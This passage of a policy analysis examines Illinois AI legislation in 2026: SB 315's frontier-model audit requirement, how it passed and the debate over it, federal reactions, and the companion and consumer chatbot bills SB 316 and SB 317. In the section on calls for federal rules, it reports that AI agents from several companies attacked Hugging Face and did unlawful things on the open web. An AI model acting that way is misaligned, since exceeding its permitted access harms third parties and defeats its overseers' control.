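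The comparison may soon need updating. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Binding standards would go further than SB 315, which lets each company set its own. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on California's implementation of SB 53, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the country. Illinois is especially likely to be affected because IEMA-OHS will have to interpret many of the same phrases, including "critical safety incident".

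## How SB 315 passed and what has followed

Edly-Allen filed the text of SB 315 on 11 May 2026, and the House passed it on 27 May with no votes against. Lawmakers and AI companies had spent the spring arguing over earlier bills on the same subject, and by May the only serious dispute left was about the yearly audit.

### The earlier bills

On 3 February Edly-Allen filed SB 3312, which had the same title as SB 315 and most of the same provisions. According to the synopsis in PRIA, it required large developers to publish a safety framework, made companies report critical safety incidents to IEMA-OHS, and set civil penalties. The synopsis does not mention an audit.

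SB 3312 had two provisions that SB 315 lacks. It would have created a consortium to develop ILCompute, a public cloud computing service, and directed the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to review the law's definitions and recommend updates. The review was the greater loss, because companies can already train very capable models below the computing threshold. SB 315 only calls for IEMA-OHS to include "recommended updates to this Act, if any" in its annual report. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after it passed SB 315.

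SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". Cunningham, who later led the May news conference, introduced it on 4 February, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it.

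A developer would have qualified for this protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report. It would not have needed either document if it could not reasonably foresee a material difference in abilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

OpenAI backed this bill. A company spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm and still let people and businesses use the technology, as quoted in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI also pointed to its work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for companies that ignore them.

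Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Two law professors also criticized it in comments to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent and recklessness are not the usual legal standard for companies doing highly dangerous things, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said that the bill would give developers near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

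The threshold would also have had the strange result that victims' families could sue a developer for negligence if its carelessness helped someone kill 90 people with a chemical weapon, but not if it helped someone kill 110.

Anthropic supported a third bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI and Anthropic both eventually supported SB 315, although it includes neither the liability shield nor the protections for children that they had respectively wanted in April. SB 315 leaves existing rights to sue unchanged.

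OpenAI's move was only a partial reversal. In April Caitlin Niedermeyer, of the company's global affairs team, told Cunningham's subcommittee that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety. She added that Illinois, California and New York could also lead, by "advancing aligned frameworks", Dougherty reports. SB 315 is much closer to the California and New York laws than SB 3444 was.

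### The votes

| Date | Vote on SB 315 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Senate Executive Committee, on Amendment 1 | 13–0 |
| 20 May | Senate Executive Committee, on Amendment 2 | 13–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate, final passage | 52–5 |
| 25 May | Full House, on suspending a procedural rule | 66–29 |
| 26 May | House Executive Committee | 12–0 |
| 27 May | Full House, final passage | 110–0 |

LegiScan lists all of these votes and shows that Edly-Allen filed two more amendments, on 20 and 21 May, which the Executive Committee never considered. The Assignments Committee cleared both for the floor on 21 May, and the Senate adopted all four amendments and passed the bill that day.

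The House voted 66–29 to suspend Rule 21, which requires advance notice before a committee hears a bill, so that its Executive Committee could take up SB 315 the next day. Members who voted no were most likely objecting to the rush, not the bill, since nobody voted against the bill itself two days later.

Dougherty reports that the five senators who voted no were all Republicans, but does not name them or give their reasons. At least 12 of the Senate's 19 Republicans must have voted yes, even if all 40 Democrats did too. LegiScan lists eight Republican senators as sponsors. Sue Rezin signed on as a chief co-sponsor the day before the Senate vote. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, did so on 27 May, after objecting to the first version. In the House, Republican leader Tony McCombie became a chief co-sponsor on the day of the vote, alongside Speaker Welch.

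The official record dates final passage to 29 May, two days after the House vote. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, filed a motion to reconsider soon after the vote. Such a motion asks a chamber to vote again, and a bill normally cannot move on while one is pending. Didech withdrew the motion on 29 May, and LegiScan lists the bill as passing both houses that day.

LegiScan does not record why Didech filed the motion, though legislators sometimes file one just to hold a bill for a day or two. The delay had no legal effect, because 29 May was still before the end-of-month deadline. News reports had already treated the matter as settled. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, wrote on 27 May that the bill was heading to Pritzker, who said on social media that evening that he looked forward to signing it.

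### What the amendments changed

The Senate made almost all the important changes in one week. The first version of the bill was the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on 11 May. She replaced the whole text with Amendment 2 on 19 May.

| | Amendment 1 (11 May) | Amendment 2 (19 May) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's qualifications | Must follow best practices | Must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show competence and have experience of using experts in frontier-model safety |
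| Auditor's independence | "Independent", with no further rule | No financial interest on either side, and no payment that depends on the result |
| Confidential material | Auditor sees unredacted material as necessary | Similar access, but the company may restrict notes, copying and removal |
| State's access to the audit report | On request, with only the redactions federal law requires | On request, with the company's own redactions |
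| First audits | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | No separate start date | From 1 January 2028 |
| Disclosure statements and fees | None | From 1 January 2027 |
| Private lawsuits | Only the attorney general can seek penalties | Same, plus a clause that the Act creates no private right of action |
| Following a federal rule instead | For incident reporting only | For the whole Act, if the federal rule requires audits |

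Schweikert reports that the amendments drew on requests and recommendations from IEMA-OHS, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. He does not say which group asked for each change, though some are easy to guess. Curran had complained in public that almost anyone could be an auditor. IEMA-OHS gained a yearly statement from each company it has to supervise and fees to pay for its new work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the limits on copying and note-taking, which protect developers' secrets, but so did every other developer.

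Amendment 2 made the audit more credible but gave the state less access to it. Under Amendment 1, IEMA-OHS and the attorney general could have asked for the auditor's report and received everything except what federal law kept secret. Amendment 2 gives them only the company's redacted version. Schweikert described this change only as protecting proprietary information. The change is probably the biggest concession developers won, because the redactions apply to the officials who have to enforce the law as well as to the public.

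The later start date was also a concession, but it was easier to justify. Under the earlier date, large developers would have had to start hiring auditors about seven months after the bill passed, and Illinois had no approved auditors. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, so the public loses less from the extra year's delay to the framework requirement than from the delay to the audit.

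The new clause on lawsuits prevents courts from inferring a right to sue under the Act, as they sometimes do when a law says nothing about one. Schweikert describes the clause as making clear that the bill creates no civil liability, but it changed less than that suggests. The Act still allows civil penalties, which Amendment 1 had already reserved for the attorney general, and people can still sue under other laws.

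Amendment 3 does not seem to have changed the definitions or the audit. In those sections, the enacted law, Public Act 104-0538, has the same wording as Amendment 2 except for a cut Edly-Allen made on the last day.

She made that cut through Amendment 4, which deleted two sentences that Amendment 2 had added to the definition of "frontier developer". The first said that a company that trains a frontier model does not count as the developer of a version that an unrelated company later makes from it. The second said that the unrelated company could itself be a frontier developer if it met the definition with respect to its modified version.

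The deleted sentences would have clarified that the original company was not responsible for other people's versions of its model. Neither they nor the enacted law makes clear how a startup should count the computing power behind a model it only fine-tunes.

### The argument over audits

At the committee hearing on 13 May, Curran said that nothing in the bill would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". He was right, because the bill at that point required independence and best practices but no qualifications. The amended bill would require auditors to show competence in auditing, have experience of employing or hiring frontier-safety specialists, and own no shares in the company they audit. Schweikert reports that the later amendments removed some Republicans' concerns, and Curran's decision to become a chief co-sponsor suggests that his were among them.

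Ninia Linero, representing TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told the committee on 20 May that Illinois would still require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety with no national standards or certification to guide them.

Part of this objection is fair. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company published its framework or ran a test it had promised, but will find it harder to judge whether senior staff have enough authority or whether a departure from the framework is "material". The Act's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial accounting, where auditors have had decades to agree on what it means. They have no comparable rules for AI safety plans.

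Auditors only have to decide whether the company complied with Section 10, not whether a model is safe, which weakens Linero's objection. The most important test in that section is whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that wants less subjective audits can write a more precise one. TechNet's complaint also leads to a circular problem, because a profession rarely develops standards for a service before anyone has to buy it.

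Didech defended the audit in the House. He told Schweikert that House legal staff and a working group of lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could do the work, and had found "a developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms as well as large international accounting firms. That is plausible, since accounting firms know how to run an audit, the specialists know about AI, and the Act lets auditors hire outside experts. But Didech is not quoted naming any firms, and it is hard to judge how many will be ready by 2028.

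#### Would startups have to pay?

The most vocal opponent was Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. He told Schweikert that the audit was an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, which would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists to comply.

The bill's text does not support this. Only a large frontier developer has to hire an auditor, and a company or group must have more than $500 million in revenue to count as one, so it can afford lawyers. Every version from 11 May onwards had the same revenue threshold, so Kudon was not describing an earlier draft.

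The computing threshold would exclude most startups even without the revenue test. Performing 10^26 operations takes roughly 25,000 H100 chips running for four months, which would cost about $145 million to rent at $2 per chip per hour. SB 3444 used a similar dollar figure in its definition of a frontier model, which also covered any model that cost more than $100 million in computing.

One of Kudon's better arguments was that smaller companies, which often adapt large models that others have released, "typically fall into that definition" of a frontier developer. "Typically" is too strong, but the definition's wording is unclear, and Amendment 4 did not clarify it. A small company that meets the definition would have to spend some staff time on the basic duties, but these would cost far less than an audit.

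Kudon also said that $500 million "is actually not that much money" for a growing AI company. The Act does not adjust the threshold for inflation or industry growth, so it will cover more companies over time. A startup could also exceed the threshold as soon as a large company bought it, because the Act counts the whole group's revenue. In both cases, the company facing the audit would have access to lawyers.

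Of the objections to SB 315, the bill's text best supports the one about consistency with other states. Kudon said that adding an audit broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework". The senators had promoted the package as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but the bill requires an audit that companies operating nationally have to do only because of Illinois. Dougherty reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. But Davis Wright Tremaine, which compared the law with New York's amended act, found that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

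How much that matters depends on the cost, and one extra audit a year costs little compared with what a frontier company spends on training. Other states could also copy the audit requirement, which would mean Illinois had raised the common standard instead of departing from it. Fernandez, speaking for Anthropic, said he hoped they would.

Kudon had not changed his mind by the time Pritzker signed the bill. He told Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*, that everything except the audit was "defensible and very close to" California's law. He also complained that the biggest AI companies were essentially regulating themselves. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because large developers write their own frameworks and the audit is the main part of the law that has someone else check whether they follow them.

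#### A low baseline

Other critics thought the bill required too little. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a positive development but a low baseline. He told Schweikert that even the companies building these systems seem unable to predict or control them reliably, and that transparency, testing and auditing should be "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability". He worried that states would treat these modest rules as the permanent standard instead of building on them.

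The argument for a de facto national standard can also be used against stricter laws. If companies and legislators value having three matching laws, anyone who wants a stricter one has to explain why it is worth breaking the match. Kudon made that objection to the audit. The audit passed anyway, so states can still go further than their predecessors, but the final version was weaker than the one Edly-Allen had filed.

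Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, helped shape the bill. He had told senators that three leading AI companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. At the signing, he acknowledged the bill's limits, telling Dougherty that a company could do everything it promised, pass its audit, and still release something dangerous. Wisor wants outside experts to assess the risks of the models themselves and their readiness for release. SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use such experts, but not to follow their advice.

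Wisor's criticism is the most serious because it applies even if the Act works as intended. Even an experienced auditor cannot fail a company for having a weak plan if the company followed it. TechNet's and Kudon's concerns are about the cost and quality of audits, and both should become easier to deal with as auditors gain experience.

### The signing

The legislature sent SB 315 to the governor on 26 June, and Pritzker signed it in Chicago on 6 July as Public Act 104-0538. *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats, called the law "the first of its kind in the country", which is true of the yearly audit but not of the law as a whole.

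Pritzker said Congress had failed to act because many of its members were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Representatives of Anthropic, one of the companies the law will regulate, attended the ceremony. Critics who spoke to Reed argued instead that the leading AI companies want the law and that it makes it harder for new ones to compete.

Didech argued at the signing that the dangers were already real. "We have already seen the first AI-inspired mass shooting," he said, and he also cited an attack on a city's water and drainage utility that used AI. SB 315 would do little about either. A shooting by a person who used a chatbot does not involve any of the three kinds of model behavior in the definition of catastrophic risk, unless the model had escaped control. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight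 and the casualties or damage exceeded the Act's thresholds. Didech's third example, Anthropic's Mythos model, fits the law better. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too powerful as a cyberweapon to release to the public, and the Act's rules on internal use are meant for models that companies keep to themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's text sets the property damage threshold at $1 billion, but both Dougherty and WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026) give it as $1 million.

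### Preparing for January 2027

IEMA-OHS has to be ready for the first duties on 1 January 2027. To collect disclosure statements and fees, the agency needs a form on its website and an estimate of what running the law will cost. It also has to set up a system for incident reports and a separate, confidential one for summaries of risk from internal use. There has been little public news of its progress.

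Pritzker has meanwhile set up an AI cabinet. Szalinski (2026), in *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*, reported on 22 September that it would explore further regulation. Under SB 315, IEMA-OHS administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, so the cabinet has no formal role in administering it.

### Washington's response

When Levy asked about Trump's threat of a federal lawsuit, Edly-Allen replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Levy reported in June that the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state over an AI law or withheld money from one. Nothing reported since suggests that it has sued over SB 315.

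The federal government could still sue Illinois. Trump's order told the attorney general to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". The White House said it would leave alone laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but a law about catastrophic risk does not clearly fit any of those categories. Federal lawyers looking for a burden that other states do not impose would probably start with the audit requirement.

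Congress could do more damage to the law than the courts. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That ban would probably cover most of SB 315, and Section 17, which lets companies follow an equivalent federal rule, would not prevent that. The draft met what Levy called "withering criticism" from important members of both parties.

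In September, Trump signed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and created a White House accord with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. WTTW News describes the accord as a nonbinding pledge for companies to regulate themselves, set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, use independent external audits, and have a board committee oversee the reports.

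Companies can ignore the federal accord without breaking any law, so it does not replace SB 315. But the accord includes outside audits, and leaders of the biggest AI companies have joined it, which makes it harder for the industry to oppose the Illinois audit by arguing that no one can carry it out. The remaining disagreement is over whether a state should be able to require audits and see the results.

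### Calls for federal rules

Since the summer, Illinois officials have asked Congress several times to act, and each time they have wanted to keep the state's own powers. Pritzker told ABC's *This Week* on 20 September that AI is dangerous "on the level of nuclear weapons" and called for federal regulation, according to ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026).

Four days later Kwame Raoul, the Illinois attorney general, joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general in a letter to Congress. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) says that recent incidents prompted the letter, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had got onto the open web and done dangerous and unlawful things. The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards models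 for reaching a goal and so can lead them to take reckless steps to get there.

They asked for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent benchmarks, and for government-led incident responses with public findings. Raoul will enforce SB 315, but it doesn't give him the power to set or oversee safety tests, or to lead incident responses and publish the findings. His office will receive confidential incident reports and can sue large developers that break the rules.

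In his November agenda for the incoming Democratic Congress, Pritzker asks for lasting federal privacy laws, energy- and water-efficient data centers, and federal requirements for AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring. WTTW News reports that he wants any federal law to build on what Illinois and other states have done rather than override it.

Congress would therefore set a minimum, and states could add to it. That would protect the Illinois audit, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they have asked for. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told Capitol News Illinois that she worried about conflicting state laws on chatbots, education and therapy as well as on frontier models.

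Didech conceded more, saying that robust federal regulation of catastrophic risk would be better than 50 different state laws, but that without it, states had "no choice but to try to fill in the gaps".

The federal government is unlikely to fill those gaps soon. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, within days of SB 315 taking effect, and a Democratic majority has little reason to preempt a law that Democrats wrote. Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and any binding federal standard would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Illinois will probably receive its first disclosure statements, and perhaps its first audit reports, before any federal rule could replace them.

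## SB 316 and SB 317: companion chatbots and customer service chatbots

SB 316, sponsored by Senator Laura Ellman of Naperville, sets safety rules for companion chatbots, AI products designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship with a user. Ellman had in mind teenage suicides in which a chatbot played a part. Such deaths fall outside SB 315, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. SB 317, from Senator Rachel Ventura of Joliet, addresses the milder problem of customers who can't tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine. The Senate passed both bills on 21 May, and both stalled in the House.

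### The deaths behind SB 316

Millions of people use companion chatbots as friends, mentors and even romantic partners, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Some teenagers and young adults have told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and the Illinois Senate Democrats said that in some of those cases no real person found out. Ellman said this was because "AI isn't necessarily trained in crisis response", Schweikert reported.

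A teenager in Florida died by suicide after an emotional relationship with a Character.ai chatbot, and the family sued. According to PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues*, the case inspired SB 243, which California enacted in 2025. At the April hearing in Illinois, Scott Wisor of Secure AI said at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican with her own chatbot bill, said some families had settled out of court, Cutinello reported.

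These individual cases do not show how often chatbots make a crisis worse or how often they help someone through one. Ellman's Illinois Senate Democrats press release cites federal figures that rank suicide as the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 14 and 25 to 34, but those figures cover all suicides, not only those involving a chatbot. SB 316's central requirement, that a chatbot point a suicidal user to a crisis line, would be worth having even if such conversations were rare, because it imposes little burden.

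### What SB 316 would require

The duties fall on "operators", the companies that make a companion available to users in Illinois. Under the engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, an operator could not offer a companion without a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves. The protocol would have to include:

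- reasonable methods for detecting such expressions;
- a notification that refers the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline;
- reasonable measures to stop the companion from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it.

The bill does not define "reasonable" or set a minimum accuracy for detection. It also would not require an operator to end the conversation, pass it to a trained person or contact a parent. A teenager could dismiss the notification and keep chatting, and no real person would know. The bill therefore only partly addresses the problem the Senate Democrats described.

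Each operator would also have to describe its protocol on its website, in enough detail to show that it exists but not enough to help users get around it. It would have to publish the number of users it referred to crisis services in the previous year, but would not have to count the users it should have referred and didn't. The published number would be hard to interpret, since a high count could mean that many users were in distress or that the software reacted to harmless remarks.

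A companion chatbot would have to tell users that they are talking to an automated system at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. The operator would also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or producing anything else that contradicts the notice. This could be the most awkward rule in the bill for apps that offer role-play, because a character who claims to be a nurse would contradict the notice whenever she mentioned her job.

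An operator that knows a user is under 18, or that directs its companion at minors, must also take reasonable measures against material that is "harmful to minors". The bill borrows that phrase from the Illinois criminal law on giving sexual material to minors, so the phrase does not cover, for example, dangerous dieting advice. Its companion must also not tell a minor to engage in "conduct that is harmful to minors", which is odd because the definition was written for material, not conduct.

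#### Enforcement

The attorney general or the state's attorney (the chief prosecutor) of any county could sue to stop a pattern of violations. A violation would also break the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection law. That law allows a civil penalty of up to $50,000, or $50,000 for each violation if the company intended to defraud. A quarter of any penalty would go to the state's fund for the 988 line, rising to half from 2032.

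SB 316 also gives a private right of action to anyone who suffers "actual damage". Bereaved families may have difficulty using it, because Illinois courts have generally required people who bring private claims under the Consumer Fraud Act to show a financial loss. A family would probably do better with a wrongful death or product liability claim. Section 30 preserves those claims by stating that the bill's remedies do not replace others, "including, but not limited to, product liability actions".

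SB 316 would also exempt chatbots from a 2025 Illinois law that restricts the use of AI in therapy, as long as they follow the companion rules and do not provide therapy. Ellman's third amendment, which the Illinois General Assembly dates to 20 May, settled the wording. The exemption changes little, because the 2025 law was already unlikely to affect a chatbot that does not provide therapy, but it could reassure an operator who worries that responding to a suicidal user might count as treatment.

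### How the definition of a companion changed

SB 316 began as SB 3384, which Ellman filed on 4 February. The earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), had the suicide protocol and the three-hour reminders but no special rules for minors. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It went to Cunningham's subcommittee on 18 February, and the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after passing SB 316 (FastDemocracy, *AI Companion Model Safety Act*, 2026).

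SB 3384 defined a companion almost exactly as New York's 2025 law on AI companions does. When Ellman moved the idea into SB 316 on 11 May, she switched to the definition in California's SB 243. By the time the Senate voted ten days later, she had gone back to New York's. Most of her other changes also narrowed the bill.

| | Amendment of 11 May | Engrossed text |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a companion | An AI system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship | A product designed to simulate a sustained relationship in three listed ways |
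| Business tools | Exempt only if used for nothing else | Exempt if primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by businesses |
| Entertainment bots that keep to their subject | Exempt in video games | Also exempt in films, television and theme parks |
| Bots used solely for driving or navigation | No exemption | Exempt |
| App stores, operating systems and search engines | Possibly covered, as companies that control access to a companion | Exempt if they only provide access |
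| Content rule for minors | No "sexually explicit content", including any material that depicts nudity | No material "harmful to minors" |
| Age of users | Operator must use what it knows to determine who is a minor | Rule applies to users whom the operator knows to be minors |
| Product liability suits | Not named | Named among the remedies that remain |

The biggest change is from what a system can do to what its maker designed it to do. Under the 11 May wording in the Illinois General Assembly amendment, a general assistant such as ChatGPT probably counted as a companion, because it gives human-like answers and many people use it for company. Under the engrossed text, a product counts only if its design simulates a relationship by doing all of the following:

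- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences to personalize the interaction and keep it going;
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal matters.

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's memory exists to make it a better assistant, and that ChatGPT does not ask people about their feelings unprompted. It is hard to predict whether a court would agree. If general assistants fall outside the definition, SB 316 would not cover some of the cases that prompted it. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in 2025 over their son's conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide.

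Companies could also easily stay outside the definition. An app that remembers everything and talks for hours about a user's private life, but never raises feelings first, has only two of the three required features, so its operator would not need a suicide protocol. California's broader wording avoids this problem but leaves more doubt about whether ordinary assistants are covered.

The engrossed text may be slightly broader than the earlier version, because it covers products that use "emotional recognition algorithms", software that infers a person's mood from words, voice or face. It also makes it less certain that the bill covers apps. It calls a companion a "product" and defines a product as "any tangible object or goods distributed in commerce", plus connected services. A talking toy clearly qualifies, but an app is not tangible, and an operator might argue that it is not "goods" either.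 That argument would probably fail, because the bill exempts app stores that merely provide access to companions, and the exemption would be pointless if the bill did not cover apps.

Some of the narrowing improved the bill. The 11 May rule against any depiction of nudity could have covered a biology lesson or a discussion of a novel, whereas the criminal-law standard depends on the material as a whole and whether it has serious value for minors. But changing the definition weakens the senators' argument that Illinois was aligning with California and New York. Those two states define a companion differently from each other, so Illinois could match only one.

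### The stricter bill, SB 3262

Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, had filed a tougher companion chatbot bill on 3 February. The Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (2026), or SB 3262, would have presumed any AI application to be a companion if it remembered past conversations with a user, as most leading assistants now do.

Besides crisis response, the bill covered the ways an app keeps people talking. It would have banned rewards or praise given on an unpredictable schedule, like slot machine payouts, to maximize time in the app. It would also have banned messages of feigned loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. Adults could have turned these features on for themselves. Cutinello's report says an adult could give permission for minors, but the bill's text bars operators from providing the features to minors at all.

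In a crisis, the app would have had to interrupt the conversation immediately. The protocol would also have covered threats of violence to others. Text chats would have carried a permanent notice that the user was talking to an AI companion, and other kinds of interaction would have included a reminder every 30 minutes. The bill also required an independent audit every two years and a yearly report to the attorney general. A user who suffered a measurable injury, including a psychological one, could have sued over a breach of the safeguards for at least $5,000 per violation plus legal fees.

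SB 3262 probably offered more protection to a lonely teenager than SB 316 does, because it addressed dependence before an emergency developed. It was also more vulnerable in court, because it barred companies from using Section 230 as a defense. Section 230 is the federal law that shields online services from many suits over other people's content, and a state cannot cancel a federal immunity. SB 3262 went to Cunningham's subcommittee on the same day as SB 3384. The design bans, the audit and the statutory damages are not in SB 316.

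### NetChoice's objections

Industry groups had accepted the general aim of protecting children. At a hearing in early May, Zack Kahn of the American Innovators Network said chatbots that interact with minors "need meaningful protections", though he raised the patchwork objection, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). After SB 316 reached the House, CCIA (2026), the computer and communications trade group, said it would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it. NetChoice (2026), another trade group, sent the House Executive Committee a longer and harsher statement on 27 May.

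NetChoice argued that the definition of a companion was broad enough to cover workplace software, such as a productivity app that learns a user's preferences or a business tool that writes personalized reports. Neither example fits the definition, because remembering preferences is only one of three required features and neither product is designed to simulate a relationship. The bill also exempts tools made and marketed for businesses. The objection would have been stronger against the 11 May version, which exempted business tools only if people used them for nothing else. It remains unclear whether the bill covers products such as a language tutor or fitness coach that remembers its users and asks how they feel, because the exemption for educational tools covers only narrow ones in schools and other instructional settings.

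NetChoice's objection about age was stronger, though not for the reason it gave. It said that the bill used a "constructive knowledge" standard, which treats a company as knowing what it should have known, and that companies would therefore collect more personal data to protect themselves. The bill refers to "information and inferences known to an operator" and states that an operator need not start collecting anything new. A company that collects less data knows of fewer users who are minors, and so has fewer duties. If anything, companies have an incentive to avoid learning users' ages, which is bad for children but not for privacy.

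A company could still "know" a great deal, because its knowledge includes any age that a user mentions in a chat the operator has a right to read, even if no employee sees it. To be safe, an operator would have to scan conversations for mentions of age. Operators of companion chatbots would already have to scan them for suicidal thoughts, so the added intrusion is smaller than NetChoice suggested.

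NetChoice was most worried about the product liability clause. It said that AI outputs were too unpredictable for rules written for physical goods, and that companies would face "unlimited liability" however careful they were. In the spring, Aden Hizkias of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had described chatbots to lawmakers as "dynamic digital services" that vary from one interaction to the next. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association had told the April hearing that liability for the ideas an AI produces would violate the First Amendment.

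Section 30 creates no new liability. It preserves the claims people can already bring, as the 11 May version did in more general terms, and deleting the words "product liability" would not stop anyone from suing. But NetChoice had some reason to care about the wording. Whether a chatbot is a product is contested, and a statute that defines companions as products and mentions product liability would help plaintiffs argue that it is. NetChoice's claim that safety work would bring a company no benefit was less convincing, because a plaintiff must still prove a defect, which is harder when a chatbot has good safeguards.

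NetChoice also objected that too many people could enforce the bill. The attorney general, injured users and the state's attorneys of all 102 Illinois counties could sue, and two prosecutors could read "reasonable measures" differently. But the same officials already enforce the Consumer Fraud Act against every other business in the state. California's companion chatbot law also lets injured users sue, so NetChoice's prediction that companies might withdraw from Illinois seems exaggerated.

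Ellman said that companies market companions "as emotional supports and trusted confidants", and that without safeguards the systems can reinforce dangerous behavior or fail to step in during a crisis. Her point about marketing is a good reply to the claim that chatbots are too unpredictable to regulate. A company that invites people to confide in its product can expect some of them to mention suicide, even if it cannot predict each answer. The Executive Committee recommended her second amendment 12–0 on 20 May, with one member not voting, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 316* (2026) roll call.

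### SB 317 and the right to know it's a bot

Under the main rule of Ventura's bill, a person who uses a conversational AI system in a chat interface to communicate with a consumer must disclose that the consumer is dealing with an automated system. Ventura described the experience behind the bill in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura legislation to require human interaction transparency for AI chatbots*: a person calls a company for help, gets nowhere, and realizes minutes later that no human was there.

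The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Consumer Artificial Intelligence Notice Act* requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure, meaning a separate message at the beginning of the interaction, in the language the consumer is using. A written disclosure must be in at least the same font size and color as the consumer's own messages, and a spoken one must clearly call attention to itself. One notice is enough for a conversation of any length.

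The rule would not help consumers reach a person. An earlier Ventura bill, SB 2995, would have required businesses to offer consumers a human during ordinary business hours, according to its synopsis from the Illinois General Assembly (2026). That requirement would have helped frustrated consumers more, but it would also have cost businesses far more.

SB 317 probably doesn't cover AI voice agents that answer ordinary telephone lines, even though Ventura's own example began with a call. The bill regulates AI only when it reaches consumers through a chat interface, which it defines as an "online interface" for exchanging text or voice messages. That definition covers a voice agent on a company's website.

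#### Notice, lawsuits and local rules

The attorney general or a state's attorney would have to give a business at least seven days' notice before suing. The business could use that time to offer an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to follow the law. Officials could accept the promise or sue anyway, even if the business had fixed the problem. Breaking the promise would count as evidence of a violation unless the business could rebut it.

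A consumer who suffered actual damage could sue under the Consumer Fraud Act without waiting seven days. Few would have a case, since a missing notice may waste people's time but seldom loses them money. A business that made the disclosure would not be liable under SB 317 for the design or answers of a chatbot it bought from another company, though other laws might still apply.

SB 317 would also stop home-rule cities from making their own rules on the subject. Home rule gives Chicago and many other Illinois municipalities broad powers of self-government. The ban is much wider than the bill's own requirements. It covers all disclosures about the use of AI in "commercial communications with consumers", so Chicago could not require a notice on telephone bots or a label on AI-generated advertisements, even though SB 317 requires neither. SB 316 has no such ban.

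### The second amendment and the two lost votes

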